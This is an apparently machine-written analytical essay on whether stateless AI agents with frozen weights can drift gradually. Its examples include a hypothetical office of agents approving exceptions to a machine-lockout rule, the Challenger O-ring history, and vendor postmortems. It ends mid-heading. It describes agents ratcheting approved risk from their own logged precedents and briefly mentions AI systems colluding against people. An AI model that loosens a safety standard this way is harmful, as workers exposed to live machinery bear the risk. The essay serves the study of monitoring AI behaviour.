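# Whether stateless AI agents following a fixed policy can drift gradually

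## What "stateless", "fixed policy" and "gradual drift" mean

An AI agent combines a language model, which takes in text and puts out text, with ordinary software that supplies the text and carries out the actions the output calls for. Suppose an office consists of identical agents that decide requests for exceptions to a safety rule that nobody may work on a machine until its power is locked off. In the first month, a maintenance crew asks to skip the lock for a two-minute adjustment, and an agent refuses. In the twelfth month, the crew sends the same request and an agent approves it, though nobody has retrained the model in between. Could this happen, and if so, what would have changed?

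Offices full of people do slide in this way. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) described how engineers and managers at NASA came to accept more and more damage to a rocket part. She called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat departures from a standard as normal because nothing bad follows. It seems to require people who remember, get used to things and defend their earlier decisions. The agents in the office do none of this unaided. Their weights, the numerical parameters set by training, are frozen once training ends. The agents are also stateless, which means that each carries nothing from one task to the next except what others put into its input. Whether such an office can still slide depends a good deal on what goes into that input.

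### The model call and the harness

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one call, software sends the model a sequence of tokens, the context. From the context and the weights the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the computation until it draws a token that marks the end of the output. Writing $x$ for the context, $\theta$ for the weights and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the output tokens, the probability of the whole output $y$ is

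$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each input. It is fixed if $\theta$ and the method of sampling tokens don't change. The formula has no term for the date or the number of previous calls, so the same $x$ gets the same probabilities in month twelve as in month one, although the sampled text may differ.

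A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages because the software around the model, called the harness, sends it the entire transcript so far with each new message added at the end. *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, a software developer's essay, describes the model as a pure function of its input text and the continuity of a chat as an illusion that the harness creates. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) represents each exchange as a function that takes the message and the accumulated history and returns the response and the updated history. The user sees only the message and the response. A harness can also put standing instructions (the prompt) at the top of the context, run tools and paste in their results, and open files that earlier sessions left behind.

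Waites does say the model has a memory, of about 200,000 tokens for most current models and perhaps a million for the largest. By "memory" he means the context window, the most text that one call can take, so he and the developer mostly disagree about the word. Some providers also store the finished computation for text that is repeated exactly at the start of calls, which Waites says can make calls ten times cheaper. This is a kind of stored state, but it only stands in for text that the harness would send anyway.

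When a long session fills the context window, the harness has to shorten the history, usually by having a model summarize it. This is called compaction. Waites tested his own version by setting the threshold to zero, so that a single message triggered it. When he asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it answered no, and when he pointed to the summary in its context, it said the summary was a briefing from the start of the conversation. After Waites added a line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, the same model with the same prompts answered correctly. This was one informal trial, but the result is what one would expect from how the model works. An agent reports on its own past by reading its context, and it guesses when the context doesn't contain the answer. Asking the agents in the office whether their standard has slipped since the first month would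 therefore be no use.

### What might drift

"The office has drifted" could mean that any of several things changed. One is the model, the function from contexts to probabilities. An engineer could check whether the model changed by sending the same context many times in both months and comparing the answers.

The system in question can also be the agent together with its files. If the harness loads a log of earlier decisions before each request, the log might be empty in month one and hold hundreds of cases by month twelve. The model then receives a different context even when the crew sends the same words, so the model and log together may behave differently while the model alone does not. An engineer could check this by sending the same request with the old log and again with the new one.

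The organization is larger than either. It includes the crews who write the requests, the managers who decide which requests need a ruling, and whoever inspects the machines afterwards. If managers stop sending short adjustments to the agents for review, more people work on live machines even though no agent has changed any answer. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues at this level that an organization can complete all its safety processes and still drift toward failure. The paper is about companies that build AI, not agents working inside an office.

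A good deal of apparent disagreement about whether stateless agents drift probably comes from people having different items on this list in mind.

### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Its solid rocket boosters were made of steel segments, and each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, to hold in the burning gas. According to the Presidential Commission's report on the accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

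In 1977 a pressure test showed that a joint designed to close under load opened instead. A NASA engineer wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but Thiokol's engineers did not believe the opening would cause significant problems. The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a primary ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. In December 1982, because it could no longer count on the secondary ring as a backup, NASA reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, which the Presidential Commission defines as loss of life or vehicle if the component fails. A Criticality 1 part needs a waiver to fly, and NASA approved one in March 1983. A flight in February 1984 then returned with two eroded rings. Thiokol's analysis put the maximum possible erosion at 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, and NASA kept flying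 with that margin of about five percent.

In January 1985, after the coldest shuttle launch to date, inspectors found that hot gas had passed primary O-rings and that heat had reached a secondary one. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". A primary O-ring from a flight that April was later found to have eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, then placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, which requires a review of the problem before each flight. He waived the constraint for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s.

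Vaughan found the same five-step sequence in launch after launch. Damage on a returned booster signaled possible danger, officials formally acknowledged the danger, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The first acceptance set a numerical standard, and once a mission had returned safely under it, that standard became a precedent. Engineers and officials therefore compared new damage with what they had allowed in the previous round rather than with the original design, which allowed none. The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time because some flights with damage were followed by flights without any, some damage seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur, and damage that kept recurring became routine.

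The Commission faulted managers for breaking rules and passing over their engineers' concerns. Vaughan began with the same view but abandoned it after thirteen months, when she found that the supposed violations she had picked for close study followed NASA's procedures. A waiver, for example, was a signed document recording that an extra review had taken place. She concluded that conformity caused the disaster. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, complained that she made the engineers "sound like puppets". His complaint has some force as a point about people, but it also explains why her account matters for agents. If people can drift while following the rules, then showing that an agent reliably follows its rules doesn't show that it can't drift.

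Vaughan does not separate the part of the slide that depended on people's memories from the part that depended on written records, but the evidence allows a rough division. The precedents were largely on paper, in waivers, problem reports and the charts for each launch review. Mulloy joined the program in November 1982, a year after the first erosion, and still carried the practice forward. In *System Effects*, Vaughan writes that newcomers may adopt such a practice without questioning it, or may object at first and then go along once they learn the reasoning behind it. A written record could also change the outcome by itself. In January 1986 the staff of NASA's problem-tracking system entered the O-ring problem as closed, in error according to Mulloy, so the constraint did not come up as open at *Challenger*'s review.

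Other parts of the process are specific to people. Engineers grew used to damage they had seen many times and became committed to decisions they had made in front of colleagues. An agent that begins every task from the same starting point has no obvious equivalent of either effect, unless someone puts a record of past events in its context.

A third group of causes hardly involves memory. Budgets and launch schedules created pressure to fly. Technical arguments that took a day at the lowest level of review were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms behind normalized deviance: production pressure, false assurance from past success, organizational structure that blocks information, and the erosion of independent oversight. Only false assurance clearly requires someone to know how earlier cases turned out.

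NASA's later history partly supports this sorting. The managers responsible for the O-ring decisions moved to other posts or retired early, but NASA went on to accept repeated foam debris strikes until one destroyed the shuttle *Columbia*, seventeen years after *Challenger*. Vaughan concludes that the causes lay in the organization. The repetition is good evidence that the pattern can continue after particular people are replaced, but weaker evidence that it needs no human memory, since the new managers had memories too.

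### Three tests for gradual drift

Gradual drift is a change in behavior that meets three conditions. The task stays the same while the behavior changes, the changes accumulate in one direction, and each change depends on earlier ones, meaning that without them it would have been smaller or would not have happened.

Even the O-ring case passes the first test less easily than one might expect. In early 1984 NASA raised the air pressure it used to check the segment joints for leaks, and the higher pressure blew more holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Those joints had shown one anomaly in nine flights before the change, and afterwards more than half of all missions had one. The cases that came up for decision were therefore getting worse, partly because of NASA's own check, and the amount of accepted damage would have risen even under a constant standard. This still counts as drift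 because the standard widened as well. NASA and Thiokol first expected no damage, then accepted erosion of the primary ring within a calculated limit, and finally flew on after a primary ring had failed to seal at all. (The depth of erosion alone would not show this change, because the deepest erosion of a primary ring in a segment joint occurred in 1981.) As for dependence, a member of the Presidential Commission suggested to Mulloy that NASA's criteria for flight had risen along with its experience of erosion, and Mulloy agreed.

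Suppose the office agents approve one request in ten and receive a hundred requests a month. In most months, the number of approvals will vary by chance between about four and sixteen. Four monthly counts in a row will rise by chance about once in twenty-four tries, so a short upward run is weak evidence of drift. This random variation has no lasting direction, and one month's count does not affect the next.

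The requests may also change. Suppose the agents approve 5% of requests for serious exceptions and 60% of requests for trivial ones. If serious requests fall from 80% of the total in month one to 40% in month twelve, the overall approval rate rises from 16% to 38%, even though the agents treat every request as they did before. An auditor can control for this by submitting the same set of requests every month.

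A step change happens all at once. If a manager adds a sentence to the prompt that permits adjustments of under five minutes, approvals jump that afternoon and then stay level. This may well be more dangerous than drift, but it can be traced to a particular person and time, and deleting the sentence should undo it. Twelve small edits over a year, each a little more permissive than the last, are harder to classify. They count as gradual drift only if each edit resulted from the earlier ones, for example because the manager saw that the last relaxation had done no harm.

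Writers on agents often use "drift" more loosely. Waites uses "context drift" for a hypothetical case in which a user mentions a gambling problem, talks about sports for four hours and then asks for betting tips, after compaction has removed the first remark. If a single compaction removed the remark, the change was a sudden step at the end of a slow process.

The first test doesn't specify whether "the same task" means the same request under the same rule or the same context down to the last token. On the stricter, token-level reading, a fixed policy cannot drift by definition, because identical contexts get identical probabilities. The looser reading is the useful one for the office, since the crew sends in a request but doesn't control which files the harness loads with it.

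## The case that a fixed policy without memory cannot drift

Someone who thinks the office agents cannot slide can argue from four premises:

1. The weights and the serving software are fixed. (Serving software means the programs that run the model on its chips and choose the tokens, along with their settings.)
2. Nothing carries over from one task to the next.
3. The prompt is fixed.
4. The inputs do not depend on past outputs, and their mix does not change.

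It follows that the agents approve, refuse and make mistakes at the same underlying rates every day. Because nothing carries over, the context for a task contains only the prompt $s$ and the request $r$. Let $D(r)$ be the share of requests that are of kind $r$, and let $\pi(a \mid s, r)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when it receives that prompt and that request. The probability of action $a$ on day $t$ is then

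$$P_t(a) = \sum_r D(r)\, \pi(a \mid s, r).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the day $t$, because fixed weights and serving software keep $\pi$ constant, the fixed prompt keeps $s$ constant, and the steady mix of requests keeps $D$ constant. It doesn't depend on the agent's earlier decisions either. If the agent had approved everything last month instead of refusing most of it, today's probabilities would be the same, so changes can't build on one another as gradual drift requires.

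By definition, a fixed policy gives identical contexts identical probabilities. The premises also guarantee that the agent receives the same context when the crew sends the same request in month one and month twelve. They are stronger than necessary in one respect, because a change in the mix of requests alone would not be drift.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. Different parties control whether the premises hold. The company that serves the model controls the weights and the serving software. The office controls the prompt and what the harness saves, but nobody fully controls which requests come in.

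### A constant error rate can look like decline

The conclusion is only that the rates stay constant, and they may be constantly bad. Suppose an agent wrongly approves 2% of forbidden requests and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it correctly refuses 100 forbidden requests in a row is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one wrong approval is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

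If an agent has a 2% chance of failing on each request, independently of the others, the chance that it fails at least once is 18% over ten requests and passes one half at the thirty-fifth. The chance of failure on each request stays at 2%, so the agent is no worse at the hundredth request than at the first.

An incident log records only wrong approvals, and it never gets shorter. Suppose an office receives ten forbidden requests a month and its agent has a 2% chance of approving each one. The chance of no incidents in the first six months is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%, and the chance of at least one in the next six is about 70%. About 21% of such offices will therefore have a clean half year followed by one with incidents, and their managers would probably conclude that the agent had deteriorated. Another 21% will have the reverse, and their managers may attribute the apparent improvement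 to whatever they changed in between.

Detecting a real change takes far more data than this. For a four in five chance of telling a 2% error rate from a 3% one, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need to submit about 3,800 forbidden requests in each of the two months. An auditor can do this with a stateless agent because processing thousands of test requests doesn't affect how it handles the next real one.

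A 2% error rate can also arise in more than one way. The agent might have a 2% chance of approving each forbidden request, or it might always approve requests with one wording that one crew in fifty happens to use. These two agents have the same average error rate until the crews discover which wording works. The crews' requests then depend on the agent's past outputs, which violates the fourth premise.

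### What people have that the agent lacks

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research group Forethought, lists some common causes of change in people's values: hunger and other physical conditions, aging, social pressure, and new information or arguments. In an office, the most important causes are more specific, but most of them depend on memory, which the agent lacks under the four premises.

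Habituation is the simplest way to drift. A supervisor who has watched fifty short adjustments go by without an injury will probably worry less about the next one. The agent receives the fifty-first request with no sign that there were fifty before it.

Pride in past decisions needs a past decision. An engineer who has signed a waiver in front of colleagues has a reason to defend it when the same question comes up again. The agent's context contains no record that it ever approved anything, so it has nothing to stay consistent with. (A model might well defend an earlier decision if someone put it in the context, but the second premise rules this out.)

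The argument is less clear for career pressure. The agent has no job to lose, but its prompt can still include pressure, such as a statement that production is behind schedule, and a model trained on human writing may respond much as a person would. Because the prompt is fixed, the statement has the same effect every day, so the rate of wrong approvals would be higher from the start but would not grow over time.

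Newcomers like Mulloy also learn from older staff, and so carry on practices they did not start. When the office starts another agent, it loads the same weights and prompt, and the new agent has no older colleague to learn from.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people's values shift in these ways because shifting was useful to their ancestors, and that developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove such tendencies. The case for the stateless agent doesn't depend on this. Even a model that had picked up every human weakness from its training data couldn't get used to anything over a year, because no information about the year reaches it.

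The lack of memory also has drawbacks. The agent can't notice that the same crew has asked eleven times or remember a near miss. It also doesn't learn from its mistakes, so a 2% error rate stays at 2% until somebody changes something.

### Locked algorithms, preserved values and AI services

Medical regulators use a similar concept, the "locked" algorithm. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines it as an algorithm that always gives the same result for the same input, however long it has been in use. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after it goes on sale, so it might read the same scan differently in March and September. A language model that samples its tokens doesn't strictly meet the definition of "locked", since one input can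 lead to several outputs, but the probabilities it assigns to those outputs do stay the same for the same input. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational page that sets no policy, adds that nobody can update a locked model's parameters or configuration. If "configuration" includes the prompt and the serving settings, the glossary's definition is close to the first and third premises combined.

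By 2019 the FDA had typically cleared only locked algorithms. A manufacturer had to submit a modified one for review if the change significantly affected performance or safety, altered the intended use, or was a major change to the algorithm. The discussion paper proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes in advance and then make them under monitoring. Congress put a version of this into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device and, once the FDA authorizes it, make the changes it covers without a new submission. The FDA therefore no longer relies on locking alone, but it still expects manufacturers to specify the changes beforehand.

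One reason for this caution is "bio-creep", which *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device* studies. The term comes from drug testing and describes the decline that can build up when each new version only has to be about as good as the previous one. The O-ring reviews had the same flaw. A locked algorithm avoids the problem because it has no next version, but it also cannot improve as more data comes in.

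*AGI and Lock-in* argues that it would be technically feasible for an institution run by advanced AI to keep pursuing the same values for millions of years. The argument starts with data storage. If an institution keeps several copies of its data and goes by the majority, the chance that random damage changes the result falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. With a 1% chance of damage to each copy, a majority of three is wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. The institution can protect computation the same way, by running each step on several machines and using the most common answer. This strongly supports the premise of fixed weights but helps less with the agent's 2% error rate. If the mistakes are random, a majority vote among three agents would reduce the rate to about 0.12%, but if the agent always approves a certain wording, all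 three will approve it.

*AGI and Lock-in* says that error correction does not protect against changes "that arise from correct processing of data". An AI's values may shift as it learns about the world, especially if they are mixed in with the rest of its thinking, as seems true of people. The paper proposes resetting systems often to a state that has passed thorough tests, and starting a fresh copy for important decisions.

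A stateless agent is the extreme case of this remedy, since it is reset after every task. However, *AGI and Lock-in* also says that constantly resetting every system is incompatible with acting competently, and that even a fresh copy needs a briefing, which can bias the result. This seems to be the main practical weakness of the second premise. An agent that remembers nothing is less useful, so the people who run it have an ongoing reason to give it notes. *AGI and Lock-in* also considers it only more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to remove.

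Drexler (2019) separates competence from learning, which gives a reason to expect AI systems that meet most of the premises. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he notes that we would still recognize a brilliant scientist's intelligence if a drug stopped the scientist from forming new long-term memories. In AI, this separation is standard practice, and each released version "can be a fixed, stable software object". He adds that software, unlike people, doesn't accumulate changes of state by default. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he describes fixed models applied to a series of problems as making "history-blind, single-move decisions".

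In both texts Drexler is concerned with control, and in the essay specifically with how to stop AI systems from colluding against people. He doesn't discuss drift, and he says only that a released version *can* be fixed. He also expects developers to pool data from many copies of a system, then build, test and release an upgraded version. Such a service could satisfy the argument's premises between releases. But each release could bring a step change, and a long series of releases could in principle add up to a gradual decline like bio-creep.

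### Testing the premises

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argue in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the three central risks they name. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, as when the plant buys new machines and crews start asking about them. Concept drift is a change in the right answer. A crew might word its request as it always has, but the plant has since sped up the machine, so an adjustment that used to be safe is now dangerous. In the office, instability would mean that a small difference in how two crews describe the same job leads to opposite decisions.

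Of these, only covariate shift contradicts a premise, because it changes the mix of inputs. Under concept drift, all four premises can hold while more people get hurt. This is a strong objection to locking as a safety policy, and Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes. It is a weaker objection to the no-drift argument, which is about what the agent does, not whether its decisions are still right. Still, anyone who relies on that argument should acknowledge that an agent can become more harmful without drifting.

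Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, a republished press release, quotes the same researchers warning about "subtle, often unrecognized parametric updates". That warning concerns the first premise, which can fail even when nobody updates the parameters. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September 2025. On 5 August a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer contexts. On 25 August a misconfiguration caused some servers to give high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. At about the same time, a change to the token-sampling code triggered a compiler bug that could remove the most probable token from consideration. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change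 sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour of 31 August the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Anthropic attributes the decline to these bugs alone. The models were the same, but the probabilities of their outputs had changed. To users this must have looked much like a gradual decline. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and complaints became more frequent over the month. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

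For a few weeks, the episode came close to meeting the three tests for gradual drift. The tasks were the same, the share of bad answers rose, and the traffic change of 29 August was harmful only because the routing error already existed. The compiler bug also depended on earlier changes. Engineers had removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault.

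A similar problem arose in the harness in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added a prompt instruction to keep text short. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Developers who called the models directly, without this harness, were unaffected.

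Stella Laurenzo, an outside observer, saw something like a trend over the same period. According to InfoQ (2026), she analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first and reasoned measurably less deeply. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms she described fit it closely. Several overlapping step changes, each affecting different users on different dates, can look like a smooth decline when combined.

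A defender of the argument can reply that all of these changes came from outside the agents. Engineers altered the servers, the settings and the prompt for reasons unrelated to the agents' earlier decisions. The recoveries support this reply, because Anthropic resolved both sets of problems by repairing or reversing its own changes, and the models themselves needed no correction. By contrast, withdrawing a memo would probably not have restored NASA's original standard for O-rings.

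The reply is right about these cases, but it leaves a narrower claim than the office would want. A manager who needs to know whether the crew will get the same answer in month twelve doesn't much care who caused a change. The argument does help diagnose a change, though. If repeated test requests show that behavior has really changed, at least one premise has failed, and an engineer can check the servers, settings, prompt and saved files in turn. Even Anthropic, which can inspect its own servers, needed about a month to find and begin fixing the routing error, and an office that rents a model from another company can't inspect the servers.

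The reply also works only if the outside changes don't depend on the agent's own decisions. If the harness saves those decisions and loads them into later contexts, the model receives new text from outside that the agent itself wrote.

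## The case that a fixed policy drifts when it reads its own past output

Suppose the office gives its agents a log. After each decision the harness adds a line recording it, and the next agent finds the whole log in its context. Suppose also that the crew always sends exactly the same request, so that only the stored text can vary. Writing $s_t$ for the stored text when request number $t$ arrives, and $a_t$ for what the agent then does (including any note it writes),

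$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t).$$

The first formula means that the software draws the action according to the probabilities the fixed policy $\pi$ gives for the current text. $F$ is the harness's rule for updating that text, for example "add the decision as a new line". Nobody edits $\pi$ or $F$, but $s_t$ changes, so the probability of approval can change with it. This is a feedback loop, because outputs become part of later inputs.

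In a made-up example, an agent with an empty log approves a request 10% of the time, and each approval in the log raises that rate by one percentage point. If the same request keeps arriving, the expected approval rate grows by a factor of 1.01 each time and reaches about 27% after a hundred requests. This passes all three tests for gradual drift because the request never changed, the rate never fell, and each rise depended on an earlier approval. Without the log, the rate would have stayed at 10%.

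The formulas show only that drift is possible. If the log has no effect on the model's output, $\pi$ gives the same probabilities for every $s_t$ and behavior does not drift. Expecting drift in real agents also requires an argument that they respond to what earlier runs wrote, and that these responses tend to shift behavior in one direction.

### What a frozen model can compute with a memory

In principle, a frozen model in this loop can carry out any computation that a computer program can. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans connected the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory, a list of named slots that each hold text or a number. In every cycle, ordinary software fetches a prompt from a slot called "op", fills in values from other slots and sends the result to the model. The software then searches the model's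 output for instructions to change slots and carries them out. These instructions can change "op" itself, so the model's output also determines which prompt comes next.

Schuurmans wrote prompts that make this system imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation if its memory tape starts with the right symbols. His machine has 15 states and 2 symbols, and one state treats both symbols alike, so 29 prompts cover every case. He sent the model each prompt with the randomness turned off, and it gave the right output every time. The model never receives any other prompt, so these 29 checks prove that the system works for as long as it runs. Without the memory, a deterministic model with a limited input is only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states.

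Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) say in a follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, that the earlier result is weakened because the outside software did some of the work when it parsed the outputs. In their new version, the software only appends the model's output to a growing text and moves the context window along. This setup is closer to an agent that rereads its own notes. With a single system prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal machine.

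So it is a mistake to infer constant behavior from frozen weights alone. The results also limit what a manager could learn by inspecting the office in month one. For universal machines in general, no method can always tell from the rules and the starting text whether a given output will ever appear. (Strictly, this requires unlimited memory. A real harness has a finite one, but it's large enough that checking every possible state is hopeless.)

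We can infer very little from the results about what an ordinary log would do. Schuurmans reports that the model's behavior was brittle, that some other models failed, and that he couldn't get reliable answers to prompts of the form "if this, then that, else something else". He had to engineer the loop carefully to get the behavior he wanted, and office logs aren't designed that carefully.

### A precedent that moves

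A much simpler rule is enough for drift. Suppose each request for an exception comes with a risk score, and the written limit is 10. The agent's instruction is to approve any risk up to 5% above the highest yet approved. If the crews always ask for as much as the agent will allow, the highest approved risk after $n$ approvals is

$$10 \times 1.05^{\,n}.$$

After fifteen approvals it reaches about 20.8, and after forty-eight about 104. An agent that would have refused a score of 20 on the first day now approves it under the same instruction.

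If the same agent is told instead to stay within 5% of the written limit, it never approves anything above 10.5, however long the log gets. Both instructions are fixed and allow a 5% margin. The only difference is that under the first, the agent measures the margin from the latest precedent, as NASA did in its O-ring reviews, rather than from the written limit.

How fast the accepted risk rises depends on what the crews request. If they never ask for more than 9, the precedent does not change. If record-setting requests fall on average halfway into the 5% band, the accepted risk doubles after about 28 of them instead of about 14. Requests above the band have no effect, because the agent refuses them. A schedule that regularly produces slightly excessive requests would therefore raise the accepted risk more than a few outrageous requests would.

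Drift also depends on $F$. If the harness keeps only the latest approval, a routine request at 6 lowers the ceiling to 6.3, and the agent becomes stricter than anybody intended. If it keeps the highest, one mistaken approval at 40 permanently raises the ceiling to at least 42. Without memory, the mistake would not affect later decisions. The increase is sudden, but later requests can raise the ceiling further.

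Language models don't use a formula to apply past cases, and they may well identify a risk of 104 as absurd. Experiments are needed to determine how closely a real agent resembles this one.

### When drift levels off

The precedent agent has nothing to pull it back. A slightly more general model shows what such a pull would do. Let $x_t$ be the level of risk the agent accepts at step $t$, and suppose that

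$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)\mu + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the previous level, $\mu$ is the level that everything else pulls toward, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with an average of zero and a typical size of $\sigma$. After $t$ steps, the expected gap between $x_t$ and $\mu$ is $\lambda^t$ times the initial gap. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it shrinks by a tenth at each step and halves about every 6.6 steps. The noise keeps disturbing the level, but old disturbances fade, so the spread settles at $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, which is about $2.3\sigma$ for $\lambda = 0.9$.

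With $\lambda = 1$, the anchor $\mu$ drops out of the equation and disturbances never fade. The spread after $t$ steps is $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, which reaches $10\sigma$ after a hundred steps and keeps growing. Noise alone would make some offices laxer and others stricter, so they would wander more than decline. But if production pressure adds 0.1 to the accepted risk at every step, the risk rises without limit when $\lambda = 1$ and by a total of 1 when $\lambda = 0.9$.

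Both versions of the precedent agent fit the equation, as long as the crews ask for the maximum. The version that uses the highest approval has $\lambda = 1.05$ and $\mu = 0$, so its distance from the anchor grows. The version that uses the written limit has $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 10.5$.

Bounded drift can still be unsafe. If the office starts at 10 but $\mu$ is 20, the expected level passes 15 at the seventh step, reaches 18.8 after twenty, and eventually levels off at 20, twice the written limit.

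It therefore matters a lot whether the prompt only sets the starting point or is also part of $\mu$. Waites describes prompts as initial conditions that compaction eventually removes, in which case their influence would fade with $\lambda^t$. His remedy is to pin important documents, so that the harness puts them back word for word after each compaction. In this equation, which he doesn't use, a pinned safety rule is part of $\mu$ and so affects every step.

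In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar equation to conversations. At each turn they measured how far a model's token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, their standard for sticking to the goal. They then estimated how the change in this distance from one turn to the next depended on its current value. The slopes ranged from about −0.96 to −2.44, and since $\lambda$ is one plus the slope, none of the fits has $\lambda$ near 1. They conclude that drift within a conversation settles at an equilibrium instead of accumulating.

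This is reasonable evidence against runaway drift over short conversations, but it is weaker than it looks. A slope of −1 means $\lambda = 0$, and pure noise around a constant level would also give a slope of about −1. Most of the slopes are close to −1, so the data may show no carry-over more than a force that restores the goal. The steepest slope implies $\lambda = -1.44$, which taken literally would mean ever larger overshoots, but it probably reflects the small amount of data. The task in which users gradually pressed the model to break its formatting rules lasted eight turns, too few to reveal a slide that takes hundreds of steps. Reminders of the goal lowered the estimated equilibrium for two of the three models in this analysis and slightly raised it for the third.

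### Where a chain of learners ends

For agents that learn from what earlier agents wrote, there is a theorem about what plays the role of $\mu$. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied iterated learning, in which each learner sees data that the previous learner produced, forms a hypothesis about it and produces data for the next. They had in mind children who learn a language from people who once learned it themselves. Their learners are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, which gives the probability $P(h)$ of every hypothesis $h$ before any data comes in. After seeing data $d$, the learner updates this to

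$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

and picks a hypothesis at random with these probabilities. All the learners have the same prior.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability that a learner holds hypothesis $h$ converges to $P(h)$ as the chain gets longer, whatever data the first learner saw. The main step is to check that the prior reproduces itself. If the previous learner's hypothesis $h'$ already follows the prior, then the probability that the next learner picks $h$ is

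$$\sum_d P(h \mid d) \sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h') = \sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h).$$

The intuition is that the original data enters the chain once, while the prior affects every step.

In the office, each session is a learner and the log is its data. The hypothesis is the agent's view of how the office interprets the lockout rule, and the prior is the view that the frozen weights and the prompt favor. Suppose there are two interpretations, strict and lenient, which agree on half of all requests. Each agent acts against its own interpretation 5% of the time and passes on one decision, and the prior gives the lenient interpretation a probability of 60%. (Griffiths and Kalish use these values in an example with two languages.) If the first agent is strict, the chance that the second is lenient is 36%. The chance rises to 50% for the third agent and 56% for the fourth, and it settles at 60%.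 If the first agent is lenient, the chance falls to 60%. The gap between the chance and 60% shrinks to about 40% of its size at each handover, so this factor plays the same role as $\lambda$.

If the learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random, the chain with the same numbers ends up lenient about 95% of the time. Any prior for leniency between 50% and 95% gives this result, so a slight leaning in the model could become a strong one in the office. An agent whose software always takes the most probable token may behave somewhat like this, although choosing tokens is not the same as choosing an interpretation.

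In other chains, the starting point never loses its influence. If the two interpretations disagreed about every request and the agents never made mistakes, an office that began strict would stay strict. Griffiths and Kalish call such a state a sink, because a chain that enters it cannot leave.

If the theorem applies even roughly, a model with frozen weights can still drift, and its weights largely determine where it ends up. A developer could in principle find that endpoint in advance, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to find a model's priors. It also cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. This may not matter much, since *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work that found the same dynamics in learners that aren't Bayesian, because they too learn imperfectly and imperfectly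 reproduce what they learned. It also cites an experiment in which people passed on a relationship between two quantities. Whatever relationship the chain began with, they arrived at a straight rising line within one to four generations.

A real log differs from these chains in ways that should mostly slow the drift. Drift is slower when each learner receives more from the one before, and a log with hundreds of cases passes on far more than a single decision. If the log keeps every case, agents can still see the strict early ones. If somebody records injuries in it, the agents also get evidence that no agent produced, which may move their decisions toward what is actually safe.

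### Herd's argument that memory changes alignment

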